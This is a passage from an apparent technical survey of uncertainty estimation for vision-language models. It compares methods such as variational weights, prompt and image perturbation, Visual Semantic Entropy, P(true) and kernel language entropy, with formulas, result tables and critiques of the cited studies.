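| 42 and 15 | Every model says "42" and "15" equally often | Aleatoric 0.25 | Aleatoric 0.25 if $x$ specifies which number the question means, otherwise epistemic 0.25 |
| 42 and 15 | Half the models always say "42", half always "15" | Epistemic 0.25 | No variance |
| Only 42 | Every model says "42" and "40" equally often | Aleatoric 0.25 | Epistemic 0.25 |
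| Only 42 | Half the models always say "42", half always "40" | Epistemic 0.25 | No variance |

The usual formula labels the type of uncertainty correctly when every model splits its probability between two valid answers, and when models assign high probability to different values for a single number. It mislabels the uncertainty when all the models are uncertain in the same way about a legible digit, and when each model favors a different valid answer.

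FUSE's formula correctly labels the uncertainty between 42 and 40. For the photograph with both numbers, the label depends on whether $x$ records which number the question refers to. It probably doesn't, since CLIP encodes the image and the question separately, and in that case FUSE would label the ambiguity epistemic. The formula also gives zero uncertainty for a model that always answers "40".

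Samples from one fixed model can't show whether its answers vary because several are valid or because the model can't answer reliably. Suppose a model answers "42" and "15" equally often for each of two photographs. One shows both numbers, while the other shows only 42 and the model misreads it half the time. The samples have the same distribution in both cases, so no calculation on the samples alone can tell the cases apart. Telling them apart requires other information, such as the image, a list of valid answers, or answers from other models or to other prompts.

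### Uncertainty in the weights

Varying a model's weights can supply some of this information. Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, train a VLM to have a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value. Each distribution is a bell curve, and training finds its mean and variance by minimizing

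$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\text{average error}\big] + \mathrm{KL}(w \,\Vert\, w_0)$$

Here $w$ is the learned distribution of the weights, $w_0$ is a prior distribution and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favors weights that fit the training data, and the KL divergence penalizes distributions far from the prior. An optimizer called IVON makes learning this distribution about as fast as ordinary training.

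To answer a question, the system draws 64 sets of weights and computes each possible answer's probability with every set. It picks the answer with the highest mean probability $\bar\mu$ and uses

$$\text{confidence} = \bar\mu - \bar\sigma$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that answer's probability across the 64 sets. Suppose "42" has a mean probability of 0.5. If every set of weights gives it 0.5, the confidence is 0.5. If half the sets give it 0.9 and the others 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.4 and the confidence drops to 0.1. Answers sampled from the averaged probabilities would look the same in both cases. The method still can't recognize ignorance that all the sets of weights share.

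Wieczorek and colleagues tested two models, ViLT and BEiT-3. Both choose from a list of 3,129 answers instead of writing text, so they are simpler than LLaVA. After training on VQAv2, they were better calibrated and better at selective answering than with standard training. The gains were largest when at most 1% of the answers given were allowed to be wrong.

Disagreement between the sets of weights explains only part of this improvement, because a single set often already gave more reliable answers than standard training. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) used the same optimizer for questions about sound and reports a similar pattern. On one task, ECE fell from 0.127 with standard training to 0.091 with only the mean weights, and to 0.079 with eight sampled sets. Three quarters of the gain required no sampling. Averaged over tasks, the share of questions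 the model could answer with at most 5% errors rose from 41.8% to 58.4% with eight sets.

### How the prompt distorts both kinds of uncertainty

The wording and layout of a prompt also affect how uncertain a model appears. Liu and colleagues studied this with 1,000 images from each of two datasets, VL_Checklist and CREPE. For each image, the model had to choose a true description from two true and two false ones. Because the researchers knew which descriptions were true, they could compute epistemic and aleatoric entropy separately.

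They changed six features that shouldn't affect the answer: the text's phrasing, the order of the options, the options' labels, the image's shape, its orientation, and the noise added to it. For each feature, they ran ten variants of the prompt and averaged the results. The table shows how well total entropy, which needs no list of valid answers, predicted GPT-4o's errors.

| Prompts | Runs | AUROC, VL_Checklist | AUROC, CREPE |
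|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 0.749 | 0.587 |
| The same prompt repeated | 10 | 0.741 | 0.608 |
| Rephrased prompts | 10 | 0.778 | 0.644 |
| Reordered options | 10 | 0.784 | 0.630 |
| All three text changes | 30 | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| All three image changes | 30 | 0.770 | 0.629 |

Rephrasing the prompt worked better than repeating it the same number of times, so the improvement doesn't come just from more runs. Changes to the text helped more than changes to the image. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because training already includes many altered images.

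They then compared the entropies from a single prompt with those from the averaged variants, which they treat as nearly free of bias. For GPT-4o, all six features changed both entropies more when the model was less confident, and this relationship was stronger for epistemic entropy. When GPT-4o's total probability for the true descriptions in VL_Checklist was 0.1 lower, the change due to option order was larger by about 0.061 for epistemic entropy and 0.006 for aleatoric entropy.

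The results for Qwen2-VL, an open model with 72 billion weights, were less consistent. On both datasets, changing the option labels had a significantly larger effect when the model was more confident. This contradicts the claim in Liu and colleagues' abstract that every bias has a greater effect at lower confidence.

A single prompt also underestimated epistemic entropy more when the model was less confident. The effect was significant in all twelve tests of GPT-4o and in eight of twelve for Qwen2-VL. For aleatoric entropy, confidence mostly had no significant effect on the direction of the change.

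Some of this difference follows from the mathematics. Suppose one order of the options gives a true description a probability of 0.9 and a false one 0.1, and another order reverses these values. The entropy is 0.33 for each order but 0.69 for the averaged probabilities. The epistemic entropy of the averaged probabilities is always at least as high as the average of the separate entropies, so single prompts must underestimate it on average. The same is not guaranteed for aleatoric entropy, because it is calculated after rescaling the probabilities of the valid answers to add up to 1.

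The underestimate still matters in practice, because sampling repeatedly from one prompt cannot measure how much the answer depends on the prompt. The gap of 0.37 in the example measures that dependence, just as the epistemic term in the usual formula measures how much the answer depends on the weights.

### Doubts about the distinction

Several researchers doubt that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are separate. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which most people would call random. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the uncertainty would then come from missing knowledge. The paper concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023)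 similarly notes that what counts as reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

The available information can also change whether uncertainty is classed as aleatoric or epistemic. *JUCAL* points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a second, sharper photograph could reduce the uncertainty about which sport a blurred picture shows. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) shows that an additional feature can also increase epistemic uncertainty. The feature may separate two overlapping classes but spread the same examples over a larger space, leaving more gaps where the model has no data.

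Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the usual way of measuring it. The definition says that more training data removes epistemic uncertainty. The measure is the last term in

$$\text{total entropy} = \text{average entropy when } J \text{ is known} + \text{mutual information between } J \text{ and the answer}$$

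where $J$ is the unknown fact about the world that the model would need to learn. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing $J$ would reduce the entropy of the answer.

Young's example has two kinds of input, 0 and 1. Every input of kind 1 has the same label, $J$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All training examples are of kind 0, and their labels are coin flips unrelated to $J$. The measure classifies the uncertainty about an input of kind 1 as entirely epistemic, because knowing $J$ would remove it. Yet more training data of kind 0 would never reduce this uncertainty, while a single example of kind 1 would eliminate it. Likewise, more photographs of baseball games wouldn't teach a VLM when an aircraft was built.

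The strict contradiction arises only if the training data never include the relevant kind of input. If even a small share of the data is relevant, collecting more will eventually remove the uncertainty, but this can take many examples. Young's bound implies that if one training example in a thousand is relevant, at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains after 500 examples. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would reduce and a part that requires data from elsewhere.

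Young also argues that disagreement between separately trained copies of a network depends on the training procedure, not on how much the network still has to learn. Training can make all the copies converge on the same prediction even when real uncertainty remains. In other cases, their disagreement only reflects the random values the weights started from. These results don't directly cover models from different developers, but they are a reason not to treat agreement as proof of knowledge. Wieczorek and colleagues' weight distributions also depend on training settings. The variance of each weight is

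$$v = \frac{1}{\lambda(h+\delta)}$$

where $h$ estimates how sharply the training error curves and $\delta$ is the weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small. Changing $\lambda$ or $\delta$ therefore directly changes how much the sampled sets of weights disagree.

### Whether the names matter

Despite these doubts, a score may predict errors whatever its parts are called. Swapping the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" in FUSE would leave every score and its AUROC unchanged. Hamidieh and colleagues' TU can likewise be useful for prediction even though its supposed aleatoric part cancels out.

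The names matter when someone uses them to choose which measurements to combine. A developer who wants both kinds of uncertainty might combine the aleatoric score from Hamidieh and colleagues with the epistemic score from Zhang and Carlone. But both scores measure how much one model's answers differ from each other, so the combination would still miss every error that the model repeats.

The names also suggest different remedies. A user can resolve the ambiguity between 42 and 15 by asking about "the number on the left", but a model that can't tell 42 from 40 needs better training or a second opinion. Choosing the remedy from the spread of one model's answers would be guesswork, even if that spread predicts errors well.

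## Tests that alter the image or the question

Altering the image or question can reveal some information that repeated sampling on a fixed input misses. If a slight blur changes the answer, the original answer probably depended on details the model could barely detect. Some researchers use such alterations to build an uncertainty score, while others use them to check whether existing scores rise when an input becomes ambiguous.

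### VL-Uncertainty

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, alter the image and the question together:

1. The VLM answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer to be judged.
2. A Gaussian blur with a radius between 0.6 and 1.4 produces five versions of the image. A small language model rephrases the question five times, at temperatures rising from 0.1 to 0.5.
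3. The mildest blur goes with the lowest rephrasing temperature, and so on. The VLM gives one sampled answer to each of the five pairs.
4. A language model groups the answers by meaning, as in semantic entropy, and the score is the entropy of the groups' shares. A score above 1 marks the original answer as wrong.

Five answers grouped by meaning can produce only seven different entropies. With natural logarithms, a split of three, one and one gives 0.95, and a split of two, two and one gives 1.05. A threshold of 1 therefore flags an answer only if no meaning occurs more than twice.

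This single entropy combines the model's own variability with its sensitivity to the input. If $i$ is the version of the input and $a$ the answer, then

$$H(a) = \underbrace{H(a \mid i)}_{\text{variability within a version}} + \underbrace{I(i;a)}_{\text{sensitivity to the version}}$$

where $H(a \mid i)$ is the average entropy for a fixed version and $I$ is mutual information. Suppose the five answers are "bag" three times and "pouch" twice, which gives an entropy of 0.67. The model may have split its probability 60 to 40 on every version, so that all of the entropy is variability. It may also have been certain each time and switched to "pouch" once the blur was strong enough, so that all of it is sensitivity. With one answer per version, the score is the same in both cases.

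A separate ambiguity term like FUSE's prior can be high even when all the answers agree, but it can't reflect how the image and question fit together. VL-Uncertainty's entropy can, because blurring a street scene may change the answer to "What number is on the bus?" without affecting the answer to "What color is the bus?" But a model that answers "tennis" to every sports question will give the same answer at every level of blur, so VL-Uncertainty misses the errors that a separate term is meant to catch.

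Zhang and colleagues compared their method, VL-Uncertainty, with ordinary semantic entropy on ten models and four benchmarks. They measured detection accuracy, which is the share of answers a method correctly labels as right or wrong. VL-Uncertainty did better in all 40 comparisons, with average gains from 2.6 points on ScienceQA to 9.7 points on LLaVA-Bench, which has only 60 questions. However, detection accuracy depends on the threshold and on how often the model is wrong. If a model errs on 80% of questions, a method that labels every answer wrong would score 80%.

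The gains also depend heavily on the settings. With the smaller LLaVA-1.5 on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions, detection accuracy was 72.5% without alterations, 77.1% with blur alone, 74.3% with rephrasing alone and 82.1% with both. Narrowing the blur radii to between 0.6 and 1.0 reduced the 82.1% to 74.3%, and using a larger model to rephrase the questions reduced it to 73.4%. None of the eleven other image alterations tested, including noise and sharpening, did better than the 74.3% from rephrasing alone. Such a large advantage for one combination of settings suggests that part of the gain came from choosing the settings on these same questions.

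A later comparison by AUROC, which needs no threshold, was much less favorable to VL-Uncertainty. In *Visual Semantic Entropy*, Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compare it with semantic entropy on three general question-answering datasets. VL-Uncertainty did better in only three of the eleven combinations of model and dataset. On MM-Vet with Qwen2.5-VL, its AUROC was 0.659, compared with 0.716 for semantic entropy. On a further dataset of misleading images, however, VL-Uncertainty seems to have done better with the same model, with an AUROC of 0.783 compared with 0.728.

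### Removing what the question is about

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Certainly Uncertain*, built a dataset of 178,000 questions in contrasting pairs. One question in each pair has an answer, and the right response to the other is some form of "I don't know". The dataset has five categories:

| Category | Why the question has no definite answer | Their label | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
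| Knowledge | It requires facts that the image doesn't show | Epistemic | 24,200 |
| Complexity | It is too complicated to answer exactly | Epistemic | 24,200 |
| Extraneous | The image lacks a necessary detail | Epistemic | 81,300 |
| Temporal | The image doesn't determine the past or future event | Aleatoric | 24,200 |
| Ambiguity | It has several possible interpretations | Aleatoric | 24,200 |

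For the extraneous category, the researchers edit the image. For photographs from VQAv2, GPT-4 identifies an important object, a segmentation model outlines it, and an inpainting model replaces it with plausible background. GPT-4V then writes a question that has an answer for the original photograph but not for the edited one. For example, if the edit removes the only bus from a street scene, "What color is the bus?" no longer has an answer. For the other four categories, the researchers leave the images unchanged, and GPT-4 reads a detailed caption and writes one question with an answer and one without.

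The automatic edits often fail. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 edited test examples and removed about 1,200, for instance because the object was still visible. The training examples made in the same way did not get this check, so perhaps a fifth of them are also invalid.

The labels don't match the usual definitions either. Chandu and colleagues count a missing object as epistemic uncertainty because information is lacking. Under the usual definition, this uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training would not reveal the color of a bus that isn't in the photograph. A test of whether a score responds to input ambiguity should therefore include the extraneous category, despite its epistemic label.

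Chandu and colleagues also propose a measure called confidence-weighted accuracy. A language model gives each answer a grade $L$ of 0, 0.5 or 1. The VLM is then asked whether its own answer is correct, and the probability it assigns to "yes", relative to "yes" and "no" together, is its confidence $P$. The answer receives

$$\begin{cases} L \cdot P & \text{if } L > 0 \\ -P & \text{if } L = 0 \end{cases}$$

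Confident correct answers therefore score highest, and confident wrong answers score lowest. Across versions of their models, the measure rose with accuracy and fell as ECE rose. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reward a confidence that matches the probability of being correct. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being fully correct and is otherwise wrong, its expected score at confidence $P$ is $(2q-1)P$. For $q = 0.6$, a confidence of 0.6 scores 0.12 on average, while a confidence of 1 scores 0.20.

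*CertainlyUncertain* tested models including LLaVA, Qwen-VL and GPT-4V, which rarely declined to answer. They were often overconfident when they answered unanswerable questions and much less confident when they admitted not knowing. GPT-4V even failed on uncertain questions it had written. The paper reports that fine-tuning on its dataset improved performance and reduced calibration error without harming results on standard question-answering benchmarks. To check whether the fine-tuned models had simply learned to recognize edited images, the researchers also removed irrelevant objects, which left the questions answerable, and performance changed little.

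These results concern the uncertainty that models express in words. A model that never answers "I don't know" may still give five different colors for the missing bus when sampled repeatedly, and a disagreement score would then detect the problem.

### Do disagreement scores respond?

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the scores themselves by altering clear questions and photographs in fifteen ways. Seven, such as blur, noise and darkening, affect the image. Five, such as typing errors or a request for an opinion, affect the question. The other three affect the match between image and question by rewriting the question so that it could refer to several objects, asking about something hidden or out of frame, or blacking out the part of the image the question is about.

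Their uncertainty reflection rate is the share of questions for which the score rises after an alteration:

$$\mathrm{URR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[U_i^{\text{altered}} > U_i^{\text{clean}}\big]$$

A score computed from samples can change even when the input doesn't, so this rate needs a reference value. Wang and colleagues get one by splitting the answers to each clean question into two sets of equal size and computing how often the score rises from one set to the other. A fixed value of 0.5 would be too high because ties count as no increase. For example, if a third of the questions had the same score twice and the rest rose or fell equally often, chance alone would give a rate of 0.33.

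They applied this test to three measures of how much ten sampled answers differ, using Gemma 4 12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each setting is one combination of alteration, dataset and model.

| What the alteration affects | Settings with a response above sampling noise | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 117 of 168 | 70% |
| Question | 61 of 120 | 51% |
| Match between image and question | 16 of 40 | 40% |

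The response to mismatches may have been weak partly because the alterations were weak. GPT-4o rewrote the questions for two of the three kinds, and nobody checked whether the rewritten questions were ambiguous. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test with CLEVR, a dataset of computer-generated scenes with a complete list of the objects in each. They edited questions so that several objects fit the description. For Gemma and Qwen, the reflection rate was 0.28 higher than after an edit that preserved the answer, which shows that disagreement does respond when the ambiguity is certain.

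Uncertainty is harder to detect with real photographs. VizWiz contains photographs taken by blind people, their questions, and crowd workers' judgments of why answers differ. Wang and colleagues selected 150 clear items, 150 with poor images, 150 with unclear questions and 122 mismatches, in which the image didn't settle the question. They measured how well scores separate each uncertain group from the clear items. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.85 for poor images, 0.89 for unclear questions and 0.80 for mismatches. Mismatches were the hardest to detect with eight of the nine models tested. On the same three groups, VL-Uncertainty scored only 0.61, 0.64 and 0.63 with Qwen, no better than semantic entropy computed with the same sampling settings (0.65, 0.67 and 0.63).

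Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the length of the answers. With Gemma 4 12B, counting the words in an answer separated poor images from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The model refused to answer for 71% of the poor images and 3% of the clear ones, and refusals tend to be longer than short factual answers. After controlling for length, the best disagreement score reached only 0.67. InternVL3.5-8B refused only 8% of the poor images. For that model, length did no better than chance (0.50), and the best disagreement score reached 0.85 after controlling for length. How much disagreement adds to length therefore depends on whether the model already says that it can't see enough.

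### Does the score rise where errors appear?

A score could respond to ambiguity and still be poor at predicting errors. Wang and colleagues test this on CLEVR questions whose answers they had verified. They compute the correlation between the change in a score and whether the answer turned from right to wrong. They call it the hallucination consistency coefficient:

$$\mathrm{HCC} = \frac{m_{\text{wrong}} - m_{\text{other}}}{s}\,\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

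Here $f$ is the share of answers that turned wrong, $m_{\text{wrong}}$ is the average change in their scores, $m_{\text{other}}$ is the average change for the rest, and $s$ is the standard deviation of all the changes. The calculation leaves out altered questions that the model declined to answer.

The coefficient is small when few answers turn wrong. If the two averages differ by half a standard deviation, the coefficient is 0.20 when 20 answers in 100 turn wrong, but 0.07 when only 2 do. In 597 of the 1,902 settings, fewer than ten answers turned wrong, which partly explains why only 693 coefficients were clearly positive.

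The median AUROC, which doesn't have this problem, was also low. The change in a score ranked answers that turned wrong above the others with a median AUROC of only 0.60, while the altered input's score alone reached 0.69. Subtracting the clean score probably hurts because it adds sampling noise from a second measurement and removes useful information, since a question that was already uncertain may need only a small change to the input to go wrong. Using the altered input's score alone is also convenient, because a user who uploads a blurred photograph usually has no clean version for comparison.

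### Adding noise to the image only

Huy and colleagues studied whether VLMs recognize visual ambiguity and found that it often doesn't show in the sampled answers. They took questions about misleading images that a model had answered wrongly, and measured how definite its internal representation of the image was by passing the vectors for the image patches through the layer that normally predicts the next word and computing the entropy of the resulting probabilities. When this entropy was low, semantic entropy was low too, even though the answers were wrong. The model's representation already favored one reading of the image, so sampling the words again changed the answers little.

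Their method, Visual Semantic Entropy (VSE), makes ten copies of the image and adds slight random noise to each, with a standard deviation of 20. The question stays the same. The VLM gives one answer per copy at a temperature of 1, and a language model groups the answers by meaning. If group $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the answers and $p_k$ is its most typical answer, the score is

$$u = \sum_{k \neq k'} w_k\, w_{k'}\, d(p_k, p_{k'})$$

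where $d$ measures the difference in meaning. For six answers of "pouch", three of "bag" and one of "pocket", the score is 0.54 if every distance is 1 and 0.27 if every distance is 0.5. With all distances equal to 1, it is the quadratic entropy that UMPIRE's $Q$ estimates, except that it counts meanings instead of wordings.

The table gives AUROCs on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that require general knowledge.

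| Model | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty | Semantic entropy with image noise | VSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.702 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.732 | 0.715 | 0.775 | 0.778 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.746 | 0.706 | 0.788 | 0.798 |

Adding noise to the image accounts for most of the improvement, and the new formula adds between 0.003 and 0.022. Adding noise doesn't require sampling more answers, but the image encoder has to process ten images instead of one.

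The same experiment reports a larger gain for SNNE, a score based on the distances between individual answers, but that gain is doubtful. The experiment lists SNNE's AUROC before noise is added as 0.700 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.651 for Gemma 3. In the main results, those values belong to Gemma 3 and LLaVA-NeXT, respectively. With the starting values from the main results, noise would raise SNNE's AUROC for Gemma 3 by 0.046 instead of the reported 0.095, and would lower it for Qwen2.5-VL by 0.024.

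VSE should help most when a model relies on its expectations instead of the picture, as in the "tennis" example. On two datasets designed to provoke such errors, its AUROC with Qwen2.5-VL was 0.650 and 0.826, compared with 0.535 and 0.728 for semantic entropy. With Gemma 3, VSE barely beat semantic entropy on the first dataset (0.665 versus 0.660) but beat it by more on the second (0.776 versus 0.700).

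It is less clear that the noise measures ambiguity in the relevant part of the image. Huy and colleagues also added noise only inside or only outside the objects mentioned in the question and answers. The AUROC was 0.791 for noise inside the objects, 0.752 for noise outside them and 0.783 for noise across the whole image. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-VL, which had an AUROC of 0.711 without noise using the same formula. If so, more than half of the gain remained when the noise didn't touch the objects. Noise probably also works by disturbing the model generally, which reveals unstable answers.

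Huy and colleagues leave the question unchanged because rephrasing tends to affect answers more than noise does. They combined rephrased questions with noisy images and grouped the answers by meaning. With Qwen2.5-VL, on average 54% of the answers in a group came from its most common rephrasing and 39% from its most common image. With Gemma 3, the difference was much smaller, at 37% and 35%. They conclude that a score based on both alterations mostly measures sensitivity to wording.

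The score's sensitivity to wording is a good reason not to call it a measure of visual ambiguity, but that sensitivity can still help predict errors. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, changes to the text improved AUROC more than changes to the image. Their model chose among fixed descriptions, whereas Huy and colleagues' models wrote their own answers. This difference may explain why different alterations worked better in the two studies.

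### Captions as a measure of ambiguity

Sampling can also measure ambiguity in the image alone. Wang and Nalisnick (2025), in *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?*, ask a VLM to describe the same image 20 times. They convert the captions into embeddings and compute

$$\text{caption diversity} = 1 - \text{average cosine similarity between two captions}$$

The measure is not specific to any question, so it is closer to the image half of FUSE's prior than to answer disagreement. Unlike that prior, it comes from the full VLM and needs no additional training.

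Wang and Nalisnick measured the diversity of models' captions for 1,000 photographs of everyday things with increasing amounts of noise, blur and other damage. Captions from every model they tested became more diverse as the damage increased. They also asked the models to sort the photographs into ten categories and to answer "unknown" when an image was too ambiguous. The images that a model labelled "unknown" had more diverse captions than those it classified.

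The method failed on photographs of galaxies. Volunteers had classified the galaxies by shape, and the share who agreed indicates how ambiguous each picture is. The models' accuracy fell as agreement fell, but caption diversity stayed flat, and allowing the models to answer "unknown" barely helped. Wang and Nalisnick attribute this to a lack of specialized knowledge. A model that hasn't learned what distinguishes a spiral galaxy will describe clear and doubtful spirals in the same general terms.

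### What a separate ambiguity term could add

Disagreement among sampled answers rises after most image alterations and when a question contains exact ambiguity, so adding an ambiguity term would often count the same uncertainty twice. The term would mainly help with unclear inputs that still produce consistent answers.

Adding noise to the image raised the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.04 to 0.06 on A-OKVQA, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain. Some of that improvement came from disturbing parts of the image unrelated to the question. The gain Zhang and Carlone report for FUSE's prior, on other datasets, is smaller and more doubtful. A developer who can sample several answers per question would therefore do better to try slightly different copies of the image first.

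A separate term for input ambiguity could still help where noise and captions fail, though it may not do so by measuring ambiguity. A Gaussian process like the one in FUSE, trained on ordinary captioned photographs, should give high variance to all galaxy pictures because they are unlike its training data. That variance could indicate that the images are unfamiliar to the model, but it probably couldn't distinguish a clear spiral from an ambiguous one.

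None of these experiments adds an embedding-based ambiguity score to a disagreement score that already uses altered images. Lau and colleagues' test of $U$ and $Q$ could be adapted to do this by predicting errors from the disagreement score alone, then adding the ambiguity score and checking whether the predictions improve on new questions.

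## Simpler scores and trained predictors on newer models

Zhang and Carlone tested FUSE only on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Seifi and colleagues compared simpler scores on twelve open VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from two generations each of the InternVL and Qwen-VL series. They tested neither FUSE nor UMPIRE, so their results are only indirect evidence of how those two methods would compare.

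Each model answered questions from five benchmarks at a temperature of 0.1, and the scores were used to predict which answers were wrong. Each score was based on the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, or disagreement in meaning among sampled answers. None of the scores requires training.

Asking the models to state their confidence as a number is a poor way to predict correctness, with an average AUROC of 0.60. When asked for a confidence between 0 and 100%, the models gave the maximum in 81% of the readable responses, and almost 10% of responses contained no readable number.

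### Token entropy

Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. If $p_l(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $l$, the entropy at that step is

$$H_l = -\sum_v p_l(v)\log p_l(v)$$

The better version of the score takes the highest $H_l$ in the answer, because a single doubtful word can make a whole answer wrong.

On short answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.75 at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises each token's probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.983 and 0.017, and their entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.09.

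That alone would not change which of two such questions ranks higher. But Seifi and colleagues compute entropy after the software discards all but the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. In the example, only one token remains, so the entropy is exactly zero. With two candidate tokens, this happens whenever the second is less than about 80% as probable as the first. Many questions therefore probably tie at zero, and no threshold can separate them.

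To measure entropy at a temperature of 1, the model generates a second answer that the user never sees, which doubles the computation. The second answer shouldn't be necessary when answers are one token long, such as an option number. The first token's probabilities depend only on the image and the question, so the software could compute the entropy from the first run before sharpening those probabilities.

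### P(true)

P(true) uses the model as a judge of its own answer. The software shows it the image, the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. If the two options have probabilities $m_T$ and $m_F$, the uncertainty score is

$$u = 1 - \frac{m_T}{m_T + m_F}$$

With $m_T = 0.6$ and $m_F = 0.2$, for example, $u$ is 0.25.

This score can be high even when all the sampled answers agree. In one of Seifi and colleagues' examples, a model gave a wrong answer to a question about the concentration of two solutions. All ten samples had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero, but $u$ was 0.65, in the 87th percentile for that benchmark. Another wrong answer with unanimous samples had a $u$ of 0.00. P(true) can therefore catch some repeated errors, though the examples don't show how many.

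P(true) was the only score that clearly improved with model size. Its average AUROC was 0.66 for models with 2 billion weights, 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion, and 0.75 for the largest. But its values were poor estimates of the error rate, with an ECE of 0.25 before recalibration.

### Kernel language entropy

Unlike semantic entropy, kernel language entropy (KLE) accounts for partial agreement between two answers. For every pair of sampled answers, a language model checks whether each implies the other, and the weight $W_{ij}$ is the number of directions in which the implication holds (0, 1 or 2). "Puppy" implies "dog" but not the reverse, so their weight is 1.

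The weights define a network of answers. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix that holds each answer's total weight, and let $L = D - W$. The score is the entropy of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix $K$:

$$K = \frac{e^{-0.3L}}{\mathrm{trace}(e^{-0.3L})}, \qquad \mathrm{KLE} = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log\lambda_i$$

If the answers are unrelated, all the eigenvalues are equal and the entropy is as high as possible. If the answers are closely linked, one eigenvalue dominates. The formulas give the following values for ten samples, with semantic entropy computed from the size of each group:

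| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | KLE |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" ten times | 0 | 0.15 |
| "Dog" five times, "puppy" five times | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| "Dog" five times, "cat" five times | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| Ten unrelated answers | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy is the same for "puppy" and "cat", while KLE is more than twice as high for "cat".

### Results by answer length

The table gives AUROCs averaged over the twelve models and the number of times the VLM runs per question, including the run for the original answer. The last two rows show results for the rule that chooses which score to use based on answer length.

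| Score | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| KLE, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Choice by length | 2 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
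| Choice by length, with abstention check | 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The compute estimates leave out the language model that compares meanings. With ten free-form answers, it may need up to 90 comparisons per question, and at 7 billion weights it is larger than the smallest VLMs in the study. But for P(true), an estimate of 2 is too high when answers are long, because the second run produces only a few tokens.

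On short answers, token entropy almost matches KLE at less than a fifth of the cost. But this average combines two different situations:

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Meanings in ten samples | Token entropy, temperature 1 | P(true) | KLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | Multiple choice | 1.4 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| MMMU | Multiple choice | 2.3 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| MM-Vet | Short free-form | 5.6 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

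With multiple choice, the model can only pick from a few options and often picks the same one every time. Suppose it gives one option a probability of 0.85 and another 0.10, which become 0.895 and 0.105 after the software discards the rest. About a third of the time, all ten samples would agree and semantic entropy would be zero. Token entropy would always be 0.34 because it is calculated directly from the probabilities.

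Short free-form answers don't collapse this way. The ten answers to an MM-Vet question had 5.6 different meanings on average, and KLE beat token entropy by 0.07. Some of these differences in meaning may be artificial, because the printed prompt for comparing two answers leaves out the question, which Kuhn and colleagues had included.

MM-Vet is closer than the multiple-choice sets to the open questions used to test UMPIRE and FUSE. But when Seifi and colleagues removed the options from ScienceQA and MMMU, KLE led token entropy by only 0.02 (0.81 against 0.79). Token entropy is therefore a strong competitor for short open answers too. This fits Lau and colleagues' finding that $Q$, which is based on answer probabilities at a temperature of 1, predicts errors about as well as the full UMPIRE score.

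The effect of length is clearest on MM-Vet, where the models answered each question once briefly and once in detail. Accuracy hardly changed, but the AUROC of token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57. A long answer has many points where several words would work equally well, so high entropy no longer indicates an error. The AUROC of P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73, probably because a full answer gives the model more to judge.

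For long answers from the four largest models, P(true) had the highest AUROC, 0.76, compared with 0.72 for KLE and 0.73 for VL-Uncertainty, the method that blurs images and rephrases questions. These scores come from only 278 questions per model, and the 60 from LLaVA-Bench together count as much as the 218 from MM-Vet. Across all the benchmarks, P(true) clearly beat KLE for only one of the four models, Qwen3-VL-32B.

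### Choosing a score by answer length

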